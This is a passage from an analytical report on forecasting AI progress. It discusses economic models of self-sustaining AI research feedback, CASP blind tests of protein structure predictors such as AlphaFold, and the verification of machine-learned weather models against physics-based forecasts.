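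Agrawal and colleagues instead divide science into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. Taken literally, this means that making the design stage 100 times as productive would make science 100 times as productive, however slow the other stages were. This makes some sense because they measure design by the productivity of each test, as in the example of the drug predictor. But once every candidate works, a better predictor cannot save any more tests, and someone still has to run the ones that remain. Agrawal and colleagues also expect human judgement to stay indispensable in at least some stages, so they do not predict anything like a 100-fold gain.

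Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. These correspond closely to s, k and σ respectively. Public benchmarks measure something like k, which is the least informative of the three once a tool is already fast.

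### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The tool discussed so far stays the same while people use it, but in a feedback loop it improves, and small gains could accumulate. A group of nine led by the METR economist Tom Cunningham asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Efficiency affects future discoveries in two ways. Past progress can make the next idea easier or harder to find, and it has mostly made it harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can help to find the next idea. The model measures each effect as an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if:

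(discovery's response to efficiency) + (discovery's response to AI capability × capability's response to efficiency) > 1

If the sum is below 1, each advance still helps, but the rate of growth falls unless people add more labour or compute.

To quantify this, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms, which must also exceed 1. They set the first, the return to research, at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third, the response of capability to efficiency, is about 6.5 in units based on the ECI. The second, the response of research effort to better AI, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

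The best available estimate is that each additional ECI point makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower.

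They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening. The strengthening matters because 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which put progress at about twice its earlier pace, is consistent with strengthening feedback but also with heavier spending on compute.

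Narrow systems matter in the model partly because the loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. It does not require skill at law or medicine, so in principle a system that could only optimise training code could drive the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" capability, though they mean a kind of skill that a general model may also have. They consider a self-sustaining acceleration in such skills more likely in the near term than one in broad skills. A narrow acceleration might do little for the wider economy if other abilities depend on scarce data.

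Weak links could also cause progress to stall. Suppose that training a model needs two processes whose compute costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency then follows the speed-up formula, with s as the share of compute that the improved process uses. If each process takes half the compute, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI began to improve the other process too. Some processes also have their own limits. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

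These results have little bearing on chip-design tools, because Cunningham and colleagues hold compute fixed in their calibration and leave research on hardware to future work. They also measure AI capability with the ECI, which has no score for a layout tool. A model that included hardware would add a loop from better chips to more capable AI and back to chip design. This loop would be slower than the software loop, because each cycle would require manufacturing new chips.

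### Do trackers catch narrow progress later?

General trackers may capture much of this indirectly. If a specialised tool designs better chips, developers will train general models with more compute, and those models will score higher on the ECI, even though the tool itself has no entry there.

The parameters of Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of that effect for chips. A response of 6.5 means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A tool that made chips 10% better would add 0.6 points, or about 16 days of progress, which would be too small to see on a chart.

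The reply holds if the benefit reaches general models that the public can test, but this takes time. Moving a chip from layout through manufacturing to a working data centre can easily take two years, and training and testing a model add months. A software improvement can reach the next training run much sooner. Either way, trackers register the effect only when it arrives, so they give no advance warning. They also cannot show the cause, so a forecaster who sees a jump would not know whether to expect a single gain or a permanently faster trend.

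*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a further reason to worry about delay. Its model uses the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this ratio exceeds 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles. That can happen before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid when the ratio does not exceed 1. A forecaster would therefore need to measure the feedback itself, for example how much of each improvement carries over into the next system, rather than rely only on the slope of a capability chart.

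Trackers only partly capture the other routes. A method developed in a narrow system does not affect their charts until someone makes it work in a general model, and it may then appear as a sudden jump. A drug-discovery system could transform medicine without helping anyone train a language model, and the first signs would be in clinical trials and economic statistics. Its profits might eventually pay for more AI chips, but that would be a very slow and weak signal.

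A state's strategic system may not appear in the trackers at all. Charles Jones's account of weak links suggests that narrow ability may go further in attack than in production, because production needs every link in a chain to work, while an attacker has to break only one. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The speed-up formula does not apply to such a system, and a low share of the world's research work would be no reason to dismiss it.

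## Protein and genome models in blind tests

Scientists need good reason to trust a prediction before it can replace a laboratory test. Since 1994, a public contest has checked predicted protein structures against new measurements every two years, so outsiders do not have to rely on developers' claims about their own systems.

### How CASP grades a prediction

Measuring a protein's folded shape can take a laboratory months or years. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest to predict structures that laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet published. The organisers release each protein's amino acid sequence, and teams typically have three weeks to predict its shape, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The average target is harder to predict than a newly published structure picked at random. Independent assessors compare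 the predictions with the measurements, and CASP (2026) bars them from competing in the parts they judge. Because the answers are not public, a program cannot do well by memorising them, although its training data may include similar proteins.

CASP's main grade for a single protein is the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, the score averages four percentages:

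GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, of their true positions, and the other three percentages use 2, 4 and 8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 60% of the atoms lie within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 92% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is their average, 83. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts largely random models at around 20, and a score of about 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves each distance.

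Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the targets change. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* describes another problem. Assessors often grade a large protein in pieces, partly because no team placed the pieces correctly relative to each other. As programs improve, assessors split proteins less, so the graded units become larger and harder, and scores can understate progress.

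### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the second version of Google DeepMind's program. AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences in a table. Two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other.

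A neural network called the Evoformer then processes this table together with a second one, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each of its 48 blocks passes information from the alignment to the pairs and back, largely through attention, a mechanism that computes how much each entry should influence the others. The pair entries must also fit together in three dimensions. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles.

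The last part, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a separate rigid body. All of them start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly moves and turns them to form a shape that fits the pair table. It temporarily ignores the bonds that join the chain, so it can correct one region without moving the rest. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network several times, which improves accuracy markedly.

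The program also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid. Across 10,795 protein chains, its average estimate for a chain had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy. A biologist can therefore see which predictions, and which parts of them, need checking.

DeepMind first trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences. The team combined the confident predictions with the PDB data and trained a new copy of the model on both.

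AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are small molecules such as drugs. It replaces the Evoformer with a network that depends less on the alignment of related sequences. It also replaces the structure module with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the developers add random noise to the atom positions of known structures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step to produce a structure. Different random starts can give different answers, so a user can generate many candidates and keep the one with the best confidence score.

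### A jump, then a plateau

Before AlphaFold, programs did badly on proteins with no known relative to use as a template. In CASP11, held in 2014, 19 groups averaged a GDT_TS of 36.4 with their first predictions on such targets, according to *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry*. The first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. CASP ranks groups by summing how far their results are above the average on each target, and *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold scored 52.8 in the hardest category and the runner-up 36.6. According to CASP, that round was the first in which the folds of most proteins were predicted correctly.

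AlphaFold 2 won by much more in 2020. Its median backbone error, measured over the best-fitting 95% of each structure, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an overview by the organisers, reports that the median GDT_TS of the closest prediction from any group passed 90. The table shows results for each kind of target from 2020 onward.

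| Target | CASP14 (2020) | CASP15 (2022) | CASP16 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT_TS above 90 | Slightly higher | Almost no change |
| Protein complexes | Far below experiment | Huge increase | Smaller increase |
| RNA | No category | Poor | Poor |
| Several shapes of one molecule | No category | Mixed | Mostly poor |
| Proteins with ligands | No category | Pilot test | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions adequate |

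The accuracy of single-protein structure predictions rose in 2018, jumped in 2020 and has since levelled off. Other teams quickly caught up with the leader. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group in 2022, because most of the best teams were using AlphaFold 2 in some form.

Two comparisons from 2024 suggest even less progress than the raw scores do. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the best GDT_HA rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but the score of a nearly unchanged baseline program also rose, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the targets had probably become easier. The best groups' lead over the baseline shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2. In *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5 on 12 single proteins, compared with 83.0 and 83.8 for two ways of running AlphaFold 3.

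Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the curve is flat because most predictions already agree with the experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Measured structures have errors too, and in 2024 a CASP assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to three of them. Most of the remaining weak predictions are for large proteins. Of the 21 graded units whose best score was below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

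CASP17 collected predictions until September 2026 and opened its conference in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for China's Xinhua news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places, including for single proteins and for complexes of immune proteins. Their program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines and selects among the results. The account came from the supercomputer centre and gives rankings without scores, so it cannot show whether the plateau has ended. Even with full scores, the average could fall although the programs had improved, because CASP deliberately sought large proteins, proteins with few known relatives and other targets that programs predict poorly for 2026.

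### What remains unsolved

Predictions of protein complexes improved sharply one round after those of single proteins, when teams applied AlphaFold to complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found only a moderate gain afterwards. Excluding antibodies, the best group's average DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a program predicts the contact between two proteins, rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.59 in 2024. Researchers commonly count 0.23 as acceptable and 0.80 as high quality, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

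Predicting how antibodies bind their targets is particularly difficult, and it matters for medicine. An antibody and its target have not evolved together over millions of years, so the alignment of related sequences contains no matching mutations that show where they touch. In 2024 the best team combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based docking method and made a very large number of attempts, but still scored poorly on three of eight targets. CASP describes immune complexes as a major failure area for current deep learning.

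Chemists developing a drug need to know where a molecule sits on its target protein and how strongly it binds. For CASP16, drug companies supplied more than 200 unpublished complexes. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, placed the molecules better than any participating team, with a median error just over 1 Å. Researchers had often counted anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want an error of no more than 1 Å, which about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions achieved.

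Predictions of binding strength were much worse. The organisers report a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Ignoring ties, about 71% of pairs of molecules were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The results did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the measured structures and asked them to predict again. Better structure prediction alone would therefore not have helped on these targets, so AlphaFold's success may not carry over to choosing drugs.

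Many proteins also move between shapes as they work, and a program that returns a single shape misses this. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one yielded an accurate structure for a shape nobody had seen before. In another test on a short flexible link between two parts of a protein, none of 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory measurement.

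### Targets unlike the training data

AlphaFold 2's developers tested it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories published after its training data cutoff, excluding any with a close relative in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than the 0.96 Å from CASP, but these were whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate pieces that CASP grades. For single proteins, the program does much more than recall known answers, and the blind rounds since 2020 support this.

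The evidence for ligand predictions is weaker. In CASP16, the proteins from drug companies were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already held similar complexes for many of them. Only one target involved a new class of molecule, and one group happened to predict it accurately, which is too little to generalise from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which performance "degrades dramatically" on novel complexes.

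*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examines how to tell which predictions to trust from seven programs of the AlphaFold 3 type. The accuracy of these programs depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. Each program can produce many structures from different random starts, and a prediction is more likely to be right when they agree. Checking for agreement does not make the programs better on unfamiliar molecules, but it could help a chemist decide when laboratory work is needed.

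CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor when the target had no known related structure. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods. The organisers think the main reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024.

According to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which relays a report in *Nature*, a group of drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures, and the resulting model performed much better than models trained on public data. This fits Epoch AI's judgement that data limit biology models more than compute does. The best predictor for drug discovery may therefore be one that the public cannot use.

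### Newer systems, outside tests and company claims

What a developer releases largely determines whether anyone can check a new system. DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's weights confidential and now grants access to them for some non-commercial uses at its own discretion, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. DeepMind's head of AI for science said the company had to balance scientists' access against the commercial plans of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet.

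In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design engine that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on hard cases of protein-ligand prediction and estimated binding strength better than physics-based simulation. These would be large advances on problems that the CASP16 entrants failed to solve. But Isomorphic has not released the model, so outside laboratories cannot repeat the results. I think the results give reason to suspect that the best private systems have passed the plateau seen in public ones, but they don't prove it.

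In 2025, researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion openly released Boltz-2, a model that predicts binding strength as well as structure. Its developers reported accuracy close to that of detailed physics simulations with about a thousandth of the computation, and better results on CASP16's binding data than any entrant. They made the CASP16 comparison after the round ended, so it was not a blind test, but anyone can run the model on new molecules.

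Company comparisons also depend on what counts as a success. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports figures from Geodesic Intelligence, whose NovaAtom-Lite succeeded on 79% of antibody complexes, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), a research paper on similar models, reports success rates at DockQ thresholds of 0.23, 0.49 and 0.80. Without a threshold, two models with similar success rates could differ greatly in quality. NovaAtom-Lite's success rate also rises with more attempts at each target, so a fair comparison would give both programs the same number of attempts.

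Some models design new proteins instead of predicting the shape of existing ones, and CASP's distance scores do not measure this ability. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that glowed in the laboratory and shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein. This is solid evidence that the model can produce a new, working protein, but it is one success that the developers chose to pursue, so it does not show how often the model's designs work.

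There is now a blind contest for design, AIntibody, in which 29 organisations submitted antibodies against part of the coronavirus spike protein, and 511 of these were tested in independent laboratory experiments. Aureka (2026), which won one of the three challenges, says its best design bound about 2,000 times as strongly as the antibody it started from. The measurement was independent, but the account is a winner's press release and covers the top designs, not the typical one. The target is also among the most studied proteins in the world. Aureka argues that this makes the contest more demanding because every entrant has the same rich data, but a win there is weak evidence of how well a method would work on proteins that few people have studied.

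Genome models are harder to grade than protein models. A protein usually has one main structure to compare a prediction with, but a change in DNA can have many effects, some of them in genes hundreds of thousands of letters away. DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, reads up to a million letters at once and predicts thousands of properties, such as how a mutation will affect the activity of genes. Dong-Ilbo's *기능 안 밝혀진 DNA 염기서열 98%… AI로 비밀 밝힌다* (2026) quotes Lee Seung-geun, a data scientist at Seoul National University, who regards it as a large engineering upgrade of earlier models and not a new kind of algorithm. He says it is still limited in predicting one person's risk of disease because it learned mainly from a reference genome that represents humanity as a whole.

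Evo 2 learned from the DNA of many species and can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without training on examples of harmful mutations. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, but the much smaller GPN-Star has beaten a model of that size, so size alone does not determine which approach is better. Models that can design useful proteins or DNA could also help someone design harmful ones.

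### What a forecaster can infer

Extrapolating from CASP results would have missed both the jump in scores after 2016 and the plateau after 2020. GDT_TS cannot exceed 100, and experimental error makes the practical ceiling somewhat lower, whereas the ECI has no maximum. The plateau for single proteins is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI in general is slowing down. The flat RNA scores are more informative, because they are far below the ceiling and better general methods have not yet made up for missing data.

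AlphaFold 2 mostly borrowed methods from general machine learning rather than supplying them. Jumper and colleagues adapted attention, which had already transformed language processing, and trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, as the language model BERT does with words. They took the idea of training on the model's own confident predictions from image recognition. In this case, progress in general machine learning was an early sign of progress in biology. AlphaFold's own inventions, such as the triangle updates, suit three-dimensional geometry better than text. One case cannot rule out that a narrow system could supply methods to general ones.

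CASP measures how accurate predictions are, not how much of a research project they replace. For many single proteins, a prediction can now replace months of laboratory work. But a drug project also has to find a molecule that binds strongly, and the blind-test scores for binding are weak. For forecasting faster drug discovery, a rise in the binding correlation from 0.42 to 0.8 would therefore matter much more than another two points of GDT_TS.

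These scores cannot show when general AI will arrive, because no formula converts GDT_TS into a time horizon. CASP also has no single score, and *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* uses three different measures for single proteins, complexes and nucleic acids. General models are beginning to attempt the same problems, but Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, finds that coding agents become much less accurate when they cannot search databases of known sequences and structures. CASP can grade only the systems that enter it or that the organisers can run themselves, so its record of progress would not include a better predictor that a company kept private.

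## Weather models in forecast verification

Weather models can be tested blind every day, rather than every two years like protein predictors, because the weather soon arrives and anyone can compare it with the forecast. Meteorologists call this comparison verification. Nobody can leak the answers in advance, and nobody has to write harder questions as the models improve, whereas METR has to write harder tasks to keep measuring time horizons.

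### How meteorologists score a forecast

The most common measure is root-mean-square error (RMSE). It gives the typical size of a forecast's misses and counts large misses more heavily:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well a forecast's departures from the normal climate match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match. A forecast of an unusually hot week can score well even if it gets the size of the heatwave somewhat wrong.

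Weather services also run many forecasts at once from slightly different starting conditions, and use the spread of this ensemble as a measure of uncertainty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole ensemble, and lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance of members from the actual value) − ½ × (average distance between members)

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which predict 20 °C and 24 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 23 °C. The members miss by 2 °C on average. The average distance between members is also 2 °C, counting each member's zero distance from itself. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average distance, or 2 − 1 = 1 °C. If both members had predicted 20 °C, the CRPS would be 3 °C.

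The "actual" value usually comes from an analysis, which is a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere that combines observations with a physics simulation. ERA5, the archive used to train GenCast, is called a reanalysis because the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced it after the event. According to Google Research's *FAQ* for its WeatherBench 2 benchmark, analyses capture large-scale weather well but can differ from station readings near the ground, especially in mountains. Analyses are a poor guide to rain because neither ERA5 nor ECMWF's daily analysis directly uses rainfall measurements.

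Researchers usually verify a model trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and a physics-based model against its own analysis. The choice of reference data makes little difference to average scores several days ahead, but it matters a great deal for record temperatures.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

Physics-based forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. ECMWF's version is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), whose high-resolution run, HRES, took around an hour to produce a ten-day forecast. Specialists improve such systems with better equations and approximations, but a longer archive of past weather does not directly make them more accurate.

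GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) learns to forecast from an archive of past weather. It covers the globe with about a million grid points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, so one snapshot contains about 235 million numbers. GraphCast takes the current snapshot and the one from six hours earlier and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the following step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast.

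In each step, the network first transfers the grid data to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. The points exchange information in 16 rounds, along short links between neighbours and long links between distant points, so weather far away can affect a local prediction within a single step. The network then transfers the result back to the grid as a change from the latest snapshot.

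Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error of its forecasts, at first over one step and later over 12 steps, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. The model makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

Training a weather model on squared error teaches it to blur its forecasts when a storm's position is uncertain. A sharp storm forecast in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm occurs and once where it was forecast. The *Change Log* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, calls this the double penalty. A blurred forecast that spreads the storm over its possible positions scores better.

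GenCast forecasts the weather with diffusion, the method that AlphaFold 3 uses for molecules. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how GenCast starts each 12-hour step from noise, refines it into one plausible state of the weather, and feeds that state into the next step. Repeating the process from fresh noise gives an ensemble of forecasts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that a 15-day ensemble forecast takes eight minutes.

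Both models still depend on physics-based forecasting. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that learned models mostly depend on ERA5 and the IFS analysis for both training and the starting conditions of each forecast. A change to the physics-based system can therefore make a learned model less accurate. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, the new version of its learned model lost skill in some areas, most in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that training on prototype data from the upgraded IFS reduced this loss.

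### From research papers to daily forecasts

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead, and GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of them. Most of the combinations where HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which the team had given little weight in training. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining combinations. Because blurring lowers RMSE, they also blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that minimised it, and GraphCast was still better on 88.0%. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) instead turns each single forecast into a set of probabilities before scoring it, and GraphCast again scores better than ECMWF's leading model.

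Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS, ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, which they describe as the top operational forecast of its kind. GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

All these tests used past weather, and Google's researchers ran two of the three. Evidence from live forecasting came when public agencies adopted the method. ECMWF put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) claimed gains of up to 20% and a thousandfold cut in energy use per forecast. It added a learned ensemble on 1 July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the AIFS's medium-range errors were 5 to 15% lower than the IFS's for most variables. ECMWF runs both systems, so it has no obvious reason to favour the learned one.

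The version that ECMWF introduced in May 2026 also forecasts waves and snow cover. ECMWF reports that this version's wave height errors are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded IFS.

NOAA launched three systems on 17 December 2025. The first, AIGFS, is GraphCast with further training on NOAA's own data, and it uses up to 99.7% less computing than its physics-based counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The second, AIGEFS, is a learned ensemble with 31 members. Its skill is comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble at 9% of the computing, according to NOAA's launch statement, reproduced in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, but NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports an extra day of skill. The latter also reports that HGEFS, which pools the two ensembles, consistently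 beats either one alone. The physics-based forecasts must therefore still contain information that the learned ones lack.

Google's newest system, WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), relies less on analyses but still needs them. ECMWF produces an analysis every six hours, and the latest one available is between six and twelve hours old. WeatherNext 3 therefore also uses satellite images that are only about an hour old and issues a new forecast every hour. This gives two to three more hours of warning for rain. The model was also trained on weather station data. At stations outside its training data, the CRPS of its short-range temperature forecasts was up to 40% lower than that of ENS.

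WeatherNext 3 improves on WeatherNext 2 by about 5% on upper-air variables, which Rasp and colleagues equate to forecasting six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. The gain came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2, whereas at the traditional rate of about a day per decade it would have taken two and a half years. In a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 was roughly 10% better than ECMWF's learned ensemble on upper-air variables over the first week of the forecast. Google's own staff ran this comparison, and six weeks is a short test period.

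### Tropical cyclones

Outsiders have checked Google's cyclone forecasts more closely than the rest. Physics-based forecasting uses coarse global models to predict a storm's path and fine local models to predict its strength, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024 the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it compares to a decade of progress. The model uses data on a 28 km grid, far coarser than specialists thought strength forecasts needed, and its developers cannot yet fully explain why it does so well.

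Google's AI weather model was first used live in the 2025 season. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, covering 13 Atlantic storms. Google's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. The comparison left out ECMWF's model, a stronger rival. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 Google's track forecasts were again ahead of all other public guidance and of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. His figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. A James Franklin also co-wrote Google's cyclone paper, so this may not be a fully independent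 check.

A team at the University at Albany tested Google's hurricane model on 385 cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026, in a study that grew out of a graduate class taught by Brian Tang. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the model beat NOAA's hurricane models at every range from one to five days, and beyond one day it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. On rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 35 miles an hour within a day, it was as reliable as existing tools and raised fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate the peak strength of storms, its quality varied between oceans, and its range of possible outcomes was too narrow. Rasp and colleagues found an even narrower range in WeatherNext 3.

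### Record-breaking weather

Critics would expect a model that learns only from past weather to forecast low peaks. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on land temperatures and winds that broke the ERA5 records from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The 2020 data alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring grid cells.

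Most of the learned models beat the physics-based model HRES across all weather, but HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. This pattern was much weaker in HRES.

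Scoring only the days that turned out to be extreme can favour models that predict extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the forecasts themselves exceeded the old record, and HRES again performed best.

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. If tomorrow has a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C, a model trained on squared error should predict the average, 35.8 °C. It won't forecast that a 38 °C record will be broken, even if it has the odds exactly right. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it will sometimes predict 40 °C.

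Zhang and colleagues had partly allowed for this. In one test, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by the same number of standard deviations, which should recover some of the records that averaging hides. HRES still distinguished record weather from ordinary weather better than GraphCast did.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction of the kind that many weather services apply. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

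| Record heat, 2022 | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Brier score improvement over raw, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Actual records per record forecast (1 is ideal) | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and the physics-based ensemble has 50. The extra members help WeatherNext 2 slightly in the first row but cannot account for the gap. The corrected ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 in that row, but only because it forecasts too many records.

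The ranking depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. In 2022 ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases and ECMWF's own analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational learned models had trained on ECMWF's analysis and clearly beat the physics-based model when scored against it, but their results against ERA5 were mixed. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in tests on 2020. Wessel and colleagues also tested the models against 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models again did better on records. Even so, 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned models' ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

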